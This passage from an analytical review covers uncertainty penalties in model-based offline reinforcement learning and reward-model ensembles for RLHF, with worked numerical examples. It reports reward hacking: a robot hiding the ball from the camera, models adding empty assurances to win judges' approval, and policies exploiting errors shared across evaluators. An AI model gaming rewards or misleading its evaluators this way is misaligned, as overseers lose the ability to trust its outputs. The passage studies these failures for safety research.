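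More pulls of the seen arm make this worse, because they reduce the uncertainty about that arm while the uncertainty about the unseen arm stays at 0.3. As the seen arm's uncertainty approaches zero, the prediction needed for the unseen arm rises from 1.04 to 1.10.

Ni and colleagues propose a Bayesian agent, which treats each model in the ensemble as a way the world might be and maximises its average return over all of them. The agent remembers what has happened so far, so it can learn to test the unseen arm and then settle on the better one. In their experiment, which allowed 100 pulls, it got slightly less reward than a cautious agent when the unseen arm was worse and clearly more when it was better. Suppose the known arm gives an average reward of 0.5 and ten pulls of the unseen arm are enough to tell which is better. Testing the unseen arm lowers the expected total from 50 to 47 if that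 arm averages 0.2, and raises it to 80 if it averages 0.8.

This advantage depends on being allowed to experiment after training. It also requires bad results to be tolerable and to show up quickly as low rewards.

Ni and colleagues then tested a full version of the agent, NEUBAY, on 33 datasets of simulated robots. The table gives average scores. For the hand and maze tasks, it compares NEUBAY with the best other method that learns a model of the world.

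| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Locomotion (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic hand (Adroit) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Mazes (AntMaze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the best average score on seven individual datasets, and three of those leads were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-quality records, as the slot machine example would lead us to expect, and on 5 of the 7 with mediocre but fairly varied records. It was among the best on only 3 of the 15 with mediocre, narrow records. Ni and colleagues call it competitive with cautious methods, which seems fair for locomotion but not for mazes.

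Ni and colleagues also put a penalty back into NEUBAY. On the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, a small penalty hardly changed the average score and the largest one reduced it from 80.1 to 57.4, but on one hopping task a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. These results count only against heavy penalties applied everywhere. NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to end an imagined run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the records, although it doesn't penalize the policy for getting there. They suggest restoring penalties where safety is critical.

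### Choosing the size of the penalty

The right λ is hard to find without trials. Ni and colleagues tuned two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real simulator, which they describe as common practice. A hospital that has only records could not tune settings this way.

A disagreement of 0.5 may be large in one task and small in another, so Upadhyay's method, UNIQ, divides the disagreement by a high percentile of the ensemble's prediction errors on records held out of training. A result above 1 means that the models disagree by more than they usually err. Removing this step reduced the score on one hopping task from 59 to 16. But the held-out records come from the same source as the training records, so they cannot be used to check the scale for actions that neither set contains.

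UNIQ also subtracts κ times the disagreement from its value estimates. Upadhyay concludes that no fixed κ suits every task, but the evidence is thin. On the two tasks cited, κ = 0 beat κ = 1 by 82.5 to 77.4 and by 58.1 to 13.7. Choosing κ separately for each of four tasks gave an average of 59.4, compared with 57.7 for κ = 0 throughout. Each figure comes from a single training run.

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces HiP3, a method that trains a pool of policies offline, from very optimistic to very pessimistic, instead of committing to one λ. In a motivating experiment, the most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, and the most optimistic did best when the researchers changed the rewards and how the simulated world behaved. HiP3 therefore chooses among the policies during use, based on the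 current state and the rewards so far. Like the Bayesian agent, it has to learn from live trials, so it helps only where mistakes are tolerable.

### What carries over to values

Most of these penalties measure uncertainty about what will happen, not about whether it is good. An AI could predict almost perfectly how a software copy of a person will run on a server, so its models' predictions would agree and the penalty would be close to zero. Nobody can predict exactly how a campaign to eliminate malaria will go, so the penalty on it would be large. Yet evaluators may be divided over whether it is good to run the copy and nearly unanimous that it is good to eliminate malaria.

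MOReL and the main proof for MOPO assume that the learner knows the reward, but Yu and colleagues explain that u can also cover errors in a learned reward if one treats the reward as part of the next state. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a guarantee for a version of MOReL that also learns the reward and defines the known region by the largest disagreement between two models that fit the data. Such results could apply to values that are settled but unknown. If the true reward is 0.6 and the model predicts 0.8, a u of at least 0.2 keeps the penalised score from exceeding the true reward. Penalties on ensembles of reward models follow the same reasoning.

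For an unsettled value, there is no true reward for u to bound, so the lower bound is meaningless. Collecting more data or training a better ensemble cannot fix this.

Penalising disagreement between evaluators can still provide a weaker guarantee. Suppose two reasonable evaluators give an outcome 8 and 3 on a common scale. Their average is 5.5, and subtracting 2.5 gives 3, which neither would consider too high. If an AI uses a score that no evaluator would consider too high at every step, and also penalises possible errors in its predictions, its penalised return is a lower bound on the plan's return as each evaluator would judge it. Steiner's proposal to give more weight to low scores has a similar effect. This guarantee doesn't require one evaluator to be right, but it covers only the points of view that the AI includes. The penalty also gives the harshest evaluator a great deal of power,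 and it works only if the scores share a scale and a zero.

The argument for trying unfamiliar options carries over less well. In a bandit problem, each pull of an arm produces a 0 or a 1, and enough pulls show which arm is better. Running software copies of people for ten years would produce many facts but no agreed reward, and the experiment might be impossible to undo. An AI can instead describe an outcome to people and ask what they think of it, without bringing it about. It could quickly learn from their answers that ending malaria has wide support, even though it is a large physical change. If it asked about the software copies, it could learn accurately how people divide and still have no agreed reward to maximise.

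## Penalising disagreement in preference learning

An ensemble of reward models gives several scores to the same response, but an optimiser needs a single number. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried three rules for combining the scores:

- The mean, μ, is the average score.
- The minimum is the lowest score that any of the models gives.
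- The variance rule uses μ − λσ², where σ² is the variance (the average squared distance of the scores from μ) and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The mean ignores disagreement. The minimum and the variance rule are forms of pessimism about the reward.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a suspect answer 2 and the other two score it −2, while all ten score an ordinary answer 0.5. The suspect answer's mean is 1.2, so an optimiser that uses the mean will choose it. Eight scores lie 0.8 above the mean and two lie 3.2 below it, so the variance is 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 10.24 = 2.56. With λ = 0.5, the variance rule gives the suspect answer 1.2 − 0.5 × 2.56 = −0.08. The ordinary answer stays at 0.5, so the optimiser chooses it. An optimiser that uses the minimum makes the same choice, because the suspect answer's lowest score is −2.

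Whether the penalised rules choose well depends on who is right about the suspect answer. If that answer is worth either 2 or −2, its expected value is lower than the ordinary answer's only when the two critics have more than a 37.5 per cent chance of being right. For an answer drawn at random, 20 per cent might be a fair guess, and the mean would choose correctly. But an optimiser that searches thousands of answers tends to find ones that the majority overrates, so the critics deserve more weight than the mean gives them.

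The penalised rules also require the models' scores to have the same zero point. Otherwise, a model whose scores are all 10 points lower than the others' would determine the minimum for every response.

### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

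where E is the average over the models' scores r, and a smaller β means more caution. The exponential turns low scores into large numbers, so they dominate the average. With β = 1, each score of 2 becomes 0.14 and each score of −2 becomes 7.39. The average over the ten models is 1.59, and its negative logarithm is −0.46.

The formula comes from imagining an adversary who reweights the models to make an answer's score as low as possible. It limits the reweighting by adding β times the KL divergence from equal weights, in nats, to the average score. At β = 1, the adversary's best move is to raise the two critics' combined weight from 20 to 93 per cent. That lowers the average score to −1.73, and the added term of 1.27 raises the result to −0.46.

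If β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change the weights, and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, reweighting becomes free, so the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score and the result is the minimum. Between these extremes, one can expand the formula as a series:

effective reward = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where κ₃ is the average cubed distance from the mean, which is negative when a few scores lie far below the rest. If the scores follow a bell curve, every term after the second is zero. What remains is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

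| Rule | Suspect answer | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Variance rule, λ = 0.5 | −0.08 | 0.5 |
| Formula, β = 1 | −0.46 | 0.5 |
| Formula, β = 0.25 | −1.60 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | −2 | 0.5 |
| Variance rule, λ = 2 | −3.92 | 0.5 |

The variance rule approximates the formula poorly here because eight scores of 2 and two of −2 are far from a bell curve. At β = 1 (λ = 0.5), the rule penalises disagreement too little. At β = 0.25 (λ = 2), it gives −3.92, whereas the formula never falls below the models' lowest score, −2.

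The variance rule also penalises unusually high scores as heavily as unusually low ones. Nine of Steiner's ten models rated a meal 2 and the tenth rated it 1,000. With λ = 0.5, the variance rule gives this meal about −44,700, so an AI using the rule would choose a meal that all ten models rated 0, even though every model rated it lower. The formula with β = 1 gives 2.1, which discounts the extreme rating without lowering the meal's score below 2.

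Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, β log E[exp(r/β)], which is never below the mean. At β = 1, it gives the suspect answer a score of 1.78. They obtain this version from a Bayesian argument that averages over the possible rewards, with no adversary. So uncertainty about a reward is not in itself a reason to lower it. The case for pessimism also depends on the claim that optimisers select for overrated answers.

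Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β, which determines the size of the penalty, equal to the KL penalty coefficient used in policy training, so that developers have one fewer number to tune. They acknowledge that the two quantities serve different purposes and need not be equal. This default can make the disagreement penalty very large. Coste and colleagues often used a KL coefficient of 0.01, which would make λ equal to 50, but they report using λ values of 0.5 and 0.1. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, so it is unclear whether their default works in practice.

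Small ensembles make any choice of λ less reliable. With five models and normally distributed scores, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71 per cent of its true value. If each model independently has a 20 per cent chance of flagging the suspect answer, all five will miss the problem about a third of the time. They will then all score the answer 2, and every rule will approve it.

### The experiments of 2023

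Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a setting much like Gao and colleagues'. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and compared responses to 46,000 prompts. Because human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time, they also made a version of the data with 25 per cent of the labels reversed. They trained five smaller reward models on the same data with different random seeds, which changed only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples.

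In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the minimum and the variance rule never overoptimised, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with a typical single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. Taking the mean also raised the score, so part of the benefit came from having several models rather than from penalising their disagreement.

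In reinforcement learning, the minimum and variance rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, stopping it took a KL penalty of 0.2, which made the final policy considerably worse. Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the models disagreed about the policy's responses. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only by about 20 per cent with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. The variance penalty therefore kept the policy to responses on which the models agreed.

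Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion later that year. They formed ensembles of five from their 25 reward models for each task, drawing the members from either five pretraining runs or one. A larger reward model then compared each selected response with one from the starting policy. The table shows the selected responses' win rates for the largest of the ensemble models.

| Reward used for selection | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant's replies, best of 32 |
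|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same pretraining run, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Different runs, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different runs, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Different runs, median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Different runs, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

For summaries, replacing a single model with the mean of five separately pretrained ones added 4.7 points, and every penalty reduced that gain. The penalised rules did slightly better than the mean only for summaries with smaller models. At the smallest size, subtracting the standard deviation raised the win rate from 72.1 to 73.1 per cent.

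The plain mean does well because averaging limits the damage one bad model can do. If one model in five overrates a response by 5 points, the mean rises by only 1. A penalty improves on this only if the models disagree about overrated responses that the mean would still choose, and it does harm when they disagree about a good response. Hahami and colleagues add that the minimum discards every score but the lowest, which is wasteful when an ensemble is small or its members are closely related.

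The amount of optimisation may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Choosing the best of 64 responses moves a policy by about 3.2 nats, compared with 8.4 for the best of 12,500. But the mean also did well in reinforcement learning, which moved the policies much further. In the summary task with the weakest KL penalty and the largest reward models, the judge gave 2.37 to the final policy trained on the mean of separately pretrained models, 2.40 to the one trained on the mean minus the standard deviation, and 1.73 to the one trained on a single model.

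Eisenstein and colleagues trained on real human comparisons, whereas Coste and colleagues used labels from another model. They also trained a separate policy to near convergence for each KL penalty rather than measuring along a single run, which can miss damage that appears later. Some of their policies got worse according to the judge while their training reward kept rising. This happened most with single reward models, often with ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run, and rarely with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. Scores from a second judge that had not been trained on the same comparisons showed more of this decline. Eisenstein and colleagues also found flawed responses that every member of an ensemble overrated, which no rule for combining scores can correct.

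### Penalising disagreement among people

In these experiments, the penalty depends on disagreement between models. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, instead uses quantiles to predict how people's ratings of a response vary, and penalises that variation. A quantile is the value below which a given share of ratings falls. If the 10 per cent quantile is −2 and the 90 per cent quantile is 3, one rating in ten is below −2 and one in ten is above 3.

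To learn the 10 per cent quantile, the model is trained with a penalty of 0.9 for each point its prediction is too high and 0.1 for each point it is too low. The total penalty is lowest when the prediction has a tenth of the ratings below it. Dorka's model learns a series of quantiles for attributes such as helpfulness and harmlessness, then mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt, producing a distribution that can have several peaks.

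Dorka then trains a policy on the average of −exp(−kr), where r is a rating from the predicted distribution and k sets the degree of caution. With k = 1/β, this puts individual responses in the same order as Hahami and colleagues' formula. If eight people in ten rate an answer 2 and two rate it −2, the policy will learn to prefer an answer that everyone rates 0.5. Dorka reports that training this way led to fewer extremely bad responses than training on the average rating.

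The predicted spread may reflect more than human disagreement. When a dataset contains only one rating per response, a model has to learn the spread from ratings of similar responses, so any difference in quality it misses will look like disagreement. Dorka's model chose the better response 91.2 per cent of the time on a standard benchmark, compared with 83.6 per cent for a Bradley-Terry model built on the same language model. But another model that predicts a single number for each attribute reached 90.8 per cent, so most of the improvement probably came from using attribute ratings. The benchmark doesn't test whether the predicted spread is correct.

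### Methods from 2026

Some recent methods reduce the influence of a doubtful score without subtracting anything from it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* divides the estimated value by a number that grows with disagreement among both models and people:

score = μ / (1 + λ(aσ_m + bσ_h)),

where σ_m is the standard deviation across an ensemble, σ_h is the standard deviation across annotators, and a and b are their weights. With the paper's settings of λ = 2 and a = b = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + σ_m + σ_h.

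Division can raise an uncertain answer's score when its estimated value is negative. In the ten-model example, σ_m is 1.6. If the annotators all agree, the suspect answer scores 1.2/2.6 = 0.46, just below the ordinary answer's 0.5. Subtracting 2 from every estimated value changes nothing that a Bradley-Terry model has learned, but it reverses the choice. The suspect answer now scores −0.8/2.6 = −0.31 and the ordinary one scores −1.5. The paper proves that more uncertainty lowers the score only when the estimated value is positive.

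The main experiment took place in a simulated grid, where reaching the goal earned 10 points and each step deducted 0.1. Trap squares appeared to be worth 4 points, but visiting them went against the true objective. On the largest grid, the method resulted in 274 trap visits in the last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 for a standard learner, a reduction of 93.6 per cent.

The agent earned an average of 1.23 points per episode, which the paper attributes to avoiding the traps. But it still gained about 11 points per episode from trap visits and lost at most 8 for its steps, so it can hardly ever have reached the goal. It seems to have become more cautious without learning to do the task.

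A further test on the smallest grid separated the two sources of disagreement. The agent visited the trap about 16 times with no discount, 9 times with a discount only for disagreement among annotators, 4 times with a discount only for disagreement in the ensemble, and close to zero times with both. Measuring both kinds of disagreement without discounting for them left the count at 13.5.

However, the annotators were simulated, and one of them gave much noisier ratings on traps (a standard deviation of 1.0) than elsewhere (0.2), so disagreement marked the traps by design. Real annotators might agree that a trap is attractive. The ensemble also predicted long-run returns rather than people's judgments, so disagreement among its members included uncertainty about what would happen next.

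*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a quantile reward model to group relative policy optimisation, a training method that generates several responses to a prompt, encourages those that score above the group's average and discourages the rest. In the paper's example, four responses answer a request for a brief and practical tip. A good response scored 8, but a long one full of buzzwords and bold text scored 20 and raised the average to 9. Training would therefore discourage the good response and strongly encourage the long one.

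The quantile model also predicts an interval for each score. Pan and colleagues use held-out data to make the intervals wide enough to contain 90 per cent of the actual ratings, and they treat the width as a measure of noise. They multiply each response's influence on training by

(signal variance) / (signal variance + noise variance).

If the real differences between responses have a variance of 4 and the noise in one response's score has a variance of 12, that response has a quarter of its usual influence. This weighting differs from pessimism because it also reduces how strongly training discourages an uncertain response that scores below average.

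Pan and colleagues tested only the reward model. On the half of the examples with the narrowest intervals, it explained 54, 79 and 98.5 per cent of the variation in ratings on three datasets. An ensemble explained 40, 63 and 88 per cent on its own most confident half. The abstract mentions less reward hacking, but Pan and colleagues leave tests of policy training to future work. They also warn that the intervals may become unreliable as the policy moves away from the data used to set them, which is when the intervals are most important for optimisation.

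Rewards can also be penalised without measuring disagreement. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalise responses that look unfamiliar in the reward model's internal representation. The penalty raised accuracy from 71.5 to 81.1 per cent in selecting among 512 answers to mathematics problems.

### Unsettled or poorly learned values

Like the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the tests of optimisation under these penalties assumed that a better answer existed. Both Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues used other models to judge their results, and the designer of the grid world fixed its true objective. Where a penalty helped, it protected values that were settled but poorly learned. The reversed labels don't change this, because each one is a mistake.

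More data can make the models agree even where people are divided, and the penalty on their disagreement then shrinks. If the models differ only because the data are limited, ten times as many comparisons will cut the variance to roughly a tenth. In the ten-model example, the penalty would fall from 1.28 to about 0.13. If the mean stayed at 1.2, the optimiser would choose the suspect answer, whether or not people had a settled view of it.

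A penalty on disagreement among people doesn't fade in this way, but even a small minority can trigger it. Suppose most people rate a response 2 and the rest rate it −2, while everyone rates an alternative 0.5. With β = 1, the formula rejects the first response once 6.5 per cent of people object to it, compared with 37.5 per cent if we use the mean. This caution seems reasonable if the objectors think the response is dangerous, but not if they merely find it too long, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

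Disagreement between models is a reason to collect more comparisons, but lasting disagreement among informed people is not. An AI that adds σ_m and σ_h loses this distinction, because σ_m = 1 and σ_h = 0 produce the same discount as σ_m = 0 and σ_h = 1. It could still use the sum to choose a response if it also reported σ_m and σ_h separately.

Researchers could test directly whether a penalty steers an optimiser away from unsettled values. They would select one set of responses with the mean and another with a penalised rule, then ask many people to rate both sets more than once, with the option of saying they can't decide. If the penalty works, people should be less divided and less undecided about the responses selected with it. The effect may well be small for penalties based on disagreement between models, since Singh and Pakrashi found only a modest correlation between how much images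 divide models and how much they divide people.

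## When all the evaluators agree and are wrong

A penalty on disagreement has no effect when evaluators agree, so it protects people only if agreement is good evidence that an outcome is good. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show which errors such a penalty misses. In a simple version of their model, evaluator j gives a response the score

q + c + uⱼ,

where q is the response's true quality, c is an error that all the evaluators share, and uⱼ is evaluator j's own error. With J evaluators whose own errors are independent,

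variance of the error in the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

The shared error c does not appear in the second formula. If five evaluators have a shared error with variance 4 and individual errors with variance 1, their disagreement is only 0.8, but the error in their average has a variance of 4.2. If they instead have no shared error and individual errors with variance 4, they disagree more, at 3.2, but their average is more accurate, with an error variance of 0.8.

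No analysis of the scores alone can recover c. Five scores of 8 could mean that the response deserves an 8, or that it deserves a 3 and all five evaluators overrate it by 5 points. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling these cases apart requires further assumptions or outside evidence about quality. If the value in question is unsettled, there is no true q, but the five matching scores make it look as if there is one.

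### Reward hacks that survive an ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors by comparing the outputs of trained policies with the data that the reward models had learned from. They trained some policies on the mean of five separately pretrained reward models and others on single members of the ensemble. The outputs drifted in the same ways under both:

- An assistant trained to be helpful began to answer in lists. Lists made up about 8 per cent of the responses in the preference data and about half of the trained policy's responses.
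- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much more of the original text.
- Summaries trained to be faithful to their source became shorter and left out numbers.

Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly amplified both preferences. Leaving out numbers is an easy way to avoid getting them wrong. The lists are harder to explain, because they were equally common among the responses annotators preferred and those they rejected. They are also the weakest example of unanimity, because the share of lists reached about 50 per cent for only three of the ensemble's members. So a rule that penalised disagreement might have slowed the change.

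Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier research that found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. They suggest that optimisation moves a policy into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Penalizing disagreement may not help when all the evaluators share the same error. For example, five reward models might have learned from summaries of ordinary length that each extra word adds 0.09, 0.095, 0.1, 0.105 or 0.11 points. If a summary is 100 words longer than usual, they add between 9 and 11 points. They all rate the longer summary as better and differ only on how much. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean still leaves a bonus of 9.3 points. The variance rule with λ = 0.5 does eventually stop rewarding extra words, because its penalty grows with the square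 of their number, but only once the summary is 2,000 words longer than usual.

### What a larger ensemble converges on

Adding reward models removes their independent errors but leaves the shared ones. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in Theorem 3 of *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They consider the policy that best trades off reward against a KL penalty with weight λ. This policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by e^(r/λ), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

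Suppose a developer trains n reward models independently by the same process and uses their mean as the reward. Let r̄ be the average score the process would give over infinitely many training runs. As n grows, the true reward the policy earns approaches what a policy trained on r̄ would earn, and the expected gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The ensemble therefore approaches the ideal result if r̄ equals the true reward, but if r̄ is biased, it approaches the policy that is best according to the biased score.

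Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove this in two steps. They first show that two policies earn similar true rewards if their reward models give similar scores to the reference policy's responses. They then use the fact that the mean of n independent draws typically differs from r̄ by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The first step involves a constant that can be as large as e^(2m/λ)/λ, where m is the largest score in absolute value. With m = 1 and λ = 0.1, that is almost 5 billion. The theorem therefore identifies what a growing ensemble converges to, but when the KL penalty is weak, it is little help in estimating how many models are needed to get close.

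For example, suppose a reference policy gives a sound answer half the time and a flattering one half the time. The true reward is 1 for the sound answer and 0 for the flattering one, but the training process on average scores them 1 and 2. With λ = 0.5, a policy trained on the true reward would give the sound answer 88 per cent of the time. A policy trained on r̄ would give it 12 per cent of the time, which is worse than the reference policy's 50 per cent.

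A large ensemble can even do more harm than a single model. If the difference between the two scores varies across models with a standard deviation of 1, some models will happen to rank the sound answer first, and policies trained on single models will give the sound answer about 22 per cent of the time on average. Averaging many models removes these lucky errors and lowers the figure to 12 per cent.

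The theorem covers the plain mean of independently trained models, not the minimum or the variance rule. Those rules would do better in this example if the models disagreed more about the flattering answer than about the sound one. If the models disagreed equally about both, a penalty would lower both scores by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged.

### Selecting for unanimous mistakes

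Optimisation makes shared errors matter more than they do for ordinary outputs. The table shows how many of 10,000 bad candidates would win unanimous approval in two situations. In the first, each evaluator independently approves a bad candidate 10 per cent of the time. In the second, 5 per cent of the candidates have a flaw that fools every evaluator, and no evaluator approves the rest.

| Number of evaluators | Independent mistakes | Shared flaw |
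|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 100 | 500 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 500 |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 500 |

Independent mistakes are the larger problem with a single evaluator, but requiring five to agree almost eliminates them and leaves the 500 shared mistakes. Penalising disagreement has much the same effect. This is a real improvement, since about 4,100 of the candidates in the first situation would fool at least one of five evaluators. But an optimiser that searches for high scores with little disagreement is also searching for candidates that fool every evaluator.

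Unanimous approval is weaker evidence after a long search than before it. If the search turns up 1,000 good candidates and 500 flawed ones that all five evaluators approve, a third of the unanimous approvals will be mistakes. The optimiser will choose one of these mistakes if the flaw raises scores by more than real quality does.

Researchers have seen this happen in experiments with mathematics problems, where they can check the answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small language model answer school problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while its accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent.

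Zhou then showed the wrong answers to three judges from different model families, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. All three accepted 44 per cent of the wrong answers before training and 55 per cent afterwards. Unanimous approval also became a weaker sign that an answer was correct. It had been 31 percentage points more common for correct answers than for wrong ones, and the difference fell to 9 points. The policy had trained only against its own judgments, so training had not rewarded it for fooling the other two families. Training against all three judges did not solve the problem.

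Shared errors do the most damage where good candidates are rare. They were rare in the test that produced these figures, because Zhou prevented the model from reasoning step by step and most of its answers were wrong. In a test where the model could reason, it was right more than 80 per cent of the time, and acceptance exceeded accuracy by only about 9 points.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on the average verdict of four evaluators from different families. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. In an earlier run with a single evaluator, the model had learned to add empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". With four evaluators, it found similar phrases that most of them endorsed. Rentschler and Roberts compare the ensemble to a poll, which can reduce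 noise but cannot remove a bias the respondents share.

### Correlated errors among language-model judges

Judges from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

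More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer keys, because good models will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong together. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same one more often than if they picked at random.

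In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much nine judges from seven companies add to one another. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

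The panel of nine judges was right, meaning it matched the human majority, 72 per cent of the time, no better than its best member. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual records would have been right 94 per cent of the time. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those, or 9 per cent. On items that divide people, a judge could depart from the majority for good reasons. But the judges' errors were also correlated on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, and there the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

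The correlations between pairs of evaluators' errors don't determine how often all the evaluators are wrong at once. Suppose three evaluators are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If all three are fully independent, they are all wrong 12.5 per cent of the time. But if the number of wrong evaluators is always one or three, with every combination equally likely, they are all wrong 25 per cent of the time. If the number is always zero or two, they are never all wrong.

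Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of mid-2026. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, and Chen's confidence interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent.

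Diversity also has less effect on shared mistakes than the correlations suggest. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two evaluators accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.2, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Halving p while keeping ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2 per cent. In this example, more accurate evaluators are therefore a better defence than more varied ones.

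Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. They found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Both models in a mixed pair accepted the same false claim 8.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.8 per cent for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, the rate was slightly higher for mixed pairs.

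It is less clear why judges make the same errors. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models write alike because their developers use similar data or train on text that other models produced, and either practice could also make judges err alike. Shared instructions may also contribute. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when all the judges received the same prompt. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge. Possible explanations include overly literal reading and a shared tendency to withhold top marks, but the data could not distinguish between them.

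### Errors that people share

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models are worth. This comparison favors the humans because their majority defines the right answer, so a mistake they all make counts as correct.

Evaluators can agree and still be wrong if they all see the same misleading evidence. Steiner gives an example in *Goodhart: Endgame*. Researchers had people judge videos of a robot's attempts to pick up a ball, and used those judgments to train it. The robot learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, which looked like success. Adding more people to watch the same video would not have corrected the mistake, but a second camera could have. An AI that describes its own plans to evaluators creates a similar risk, since optimisation can favour descriptions that mislead everyone.

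Moral agreement can be mistaken as well. In 1958, a Gallup poll found that 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. In 2021, 94 per cent approved. Assuming that everyone else disapproved, two randomly chosen people would have disagreed 7.7 per cent of the time in 1958 and 11.3 per cent of the time in 2021, so the question would have looked more settled in 1958 by a measure of disagreement.

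Americans' earlier view drew support from false beliefs about race, so informed reflection would probably have overturned it for many people. That makes the view unsettled even if morality depends on people's own attitudes and, as a sceptic could argue, Americans' values changed without either generation making an error. The polls don't show how much of the change came from reflection, since many of the people who held the earlier view had died by 2021.

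In other cases, the apparent consensus existed only because nobody asked the dissenters. Slave owners widely agreed that slavery was acceptable, but the people they enslaved did not. A panel that included everyone affected would have been deeply divided. Disagreement can expose this kind of error if the panel is broad enough, though future people and animals cannot sit on any panel.

Most past societies agreed on some practice that later ones condemned, and ours probably does too. Evaluator disagreement cannot identify such practices today, because few people dispute them. The danger is greatest if a powerful AI makes the current consensus hard to revise. Americans in 1958 could change their minds later, but they would have lost that chance if an AI had permanently arranged society around their verdict.

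People can also agree without having a view. Suppose a company wants to erase software copies of people, and nobody has run these copies for years. If it asks the public about "deleting unused backups", everyone may approve. If it asks about "ending the lives of dormant people", everyone may refuse. The spread is zero both times because people who have never considered the question base their answers on its wording, which is the same for everyone. Unlike the inconsistent ratings of chatbot greetings, which also came from non-attitudes, these answers could stay the same however often the company repeated one version of the question.

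### Outcomes that change their evaluators

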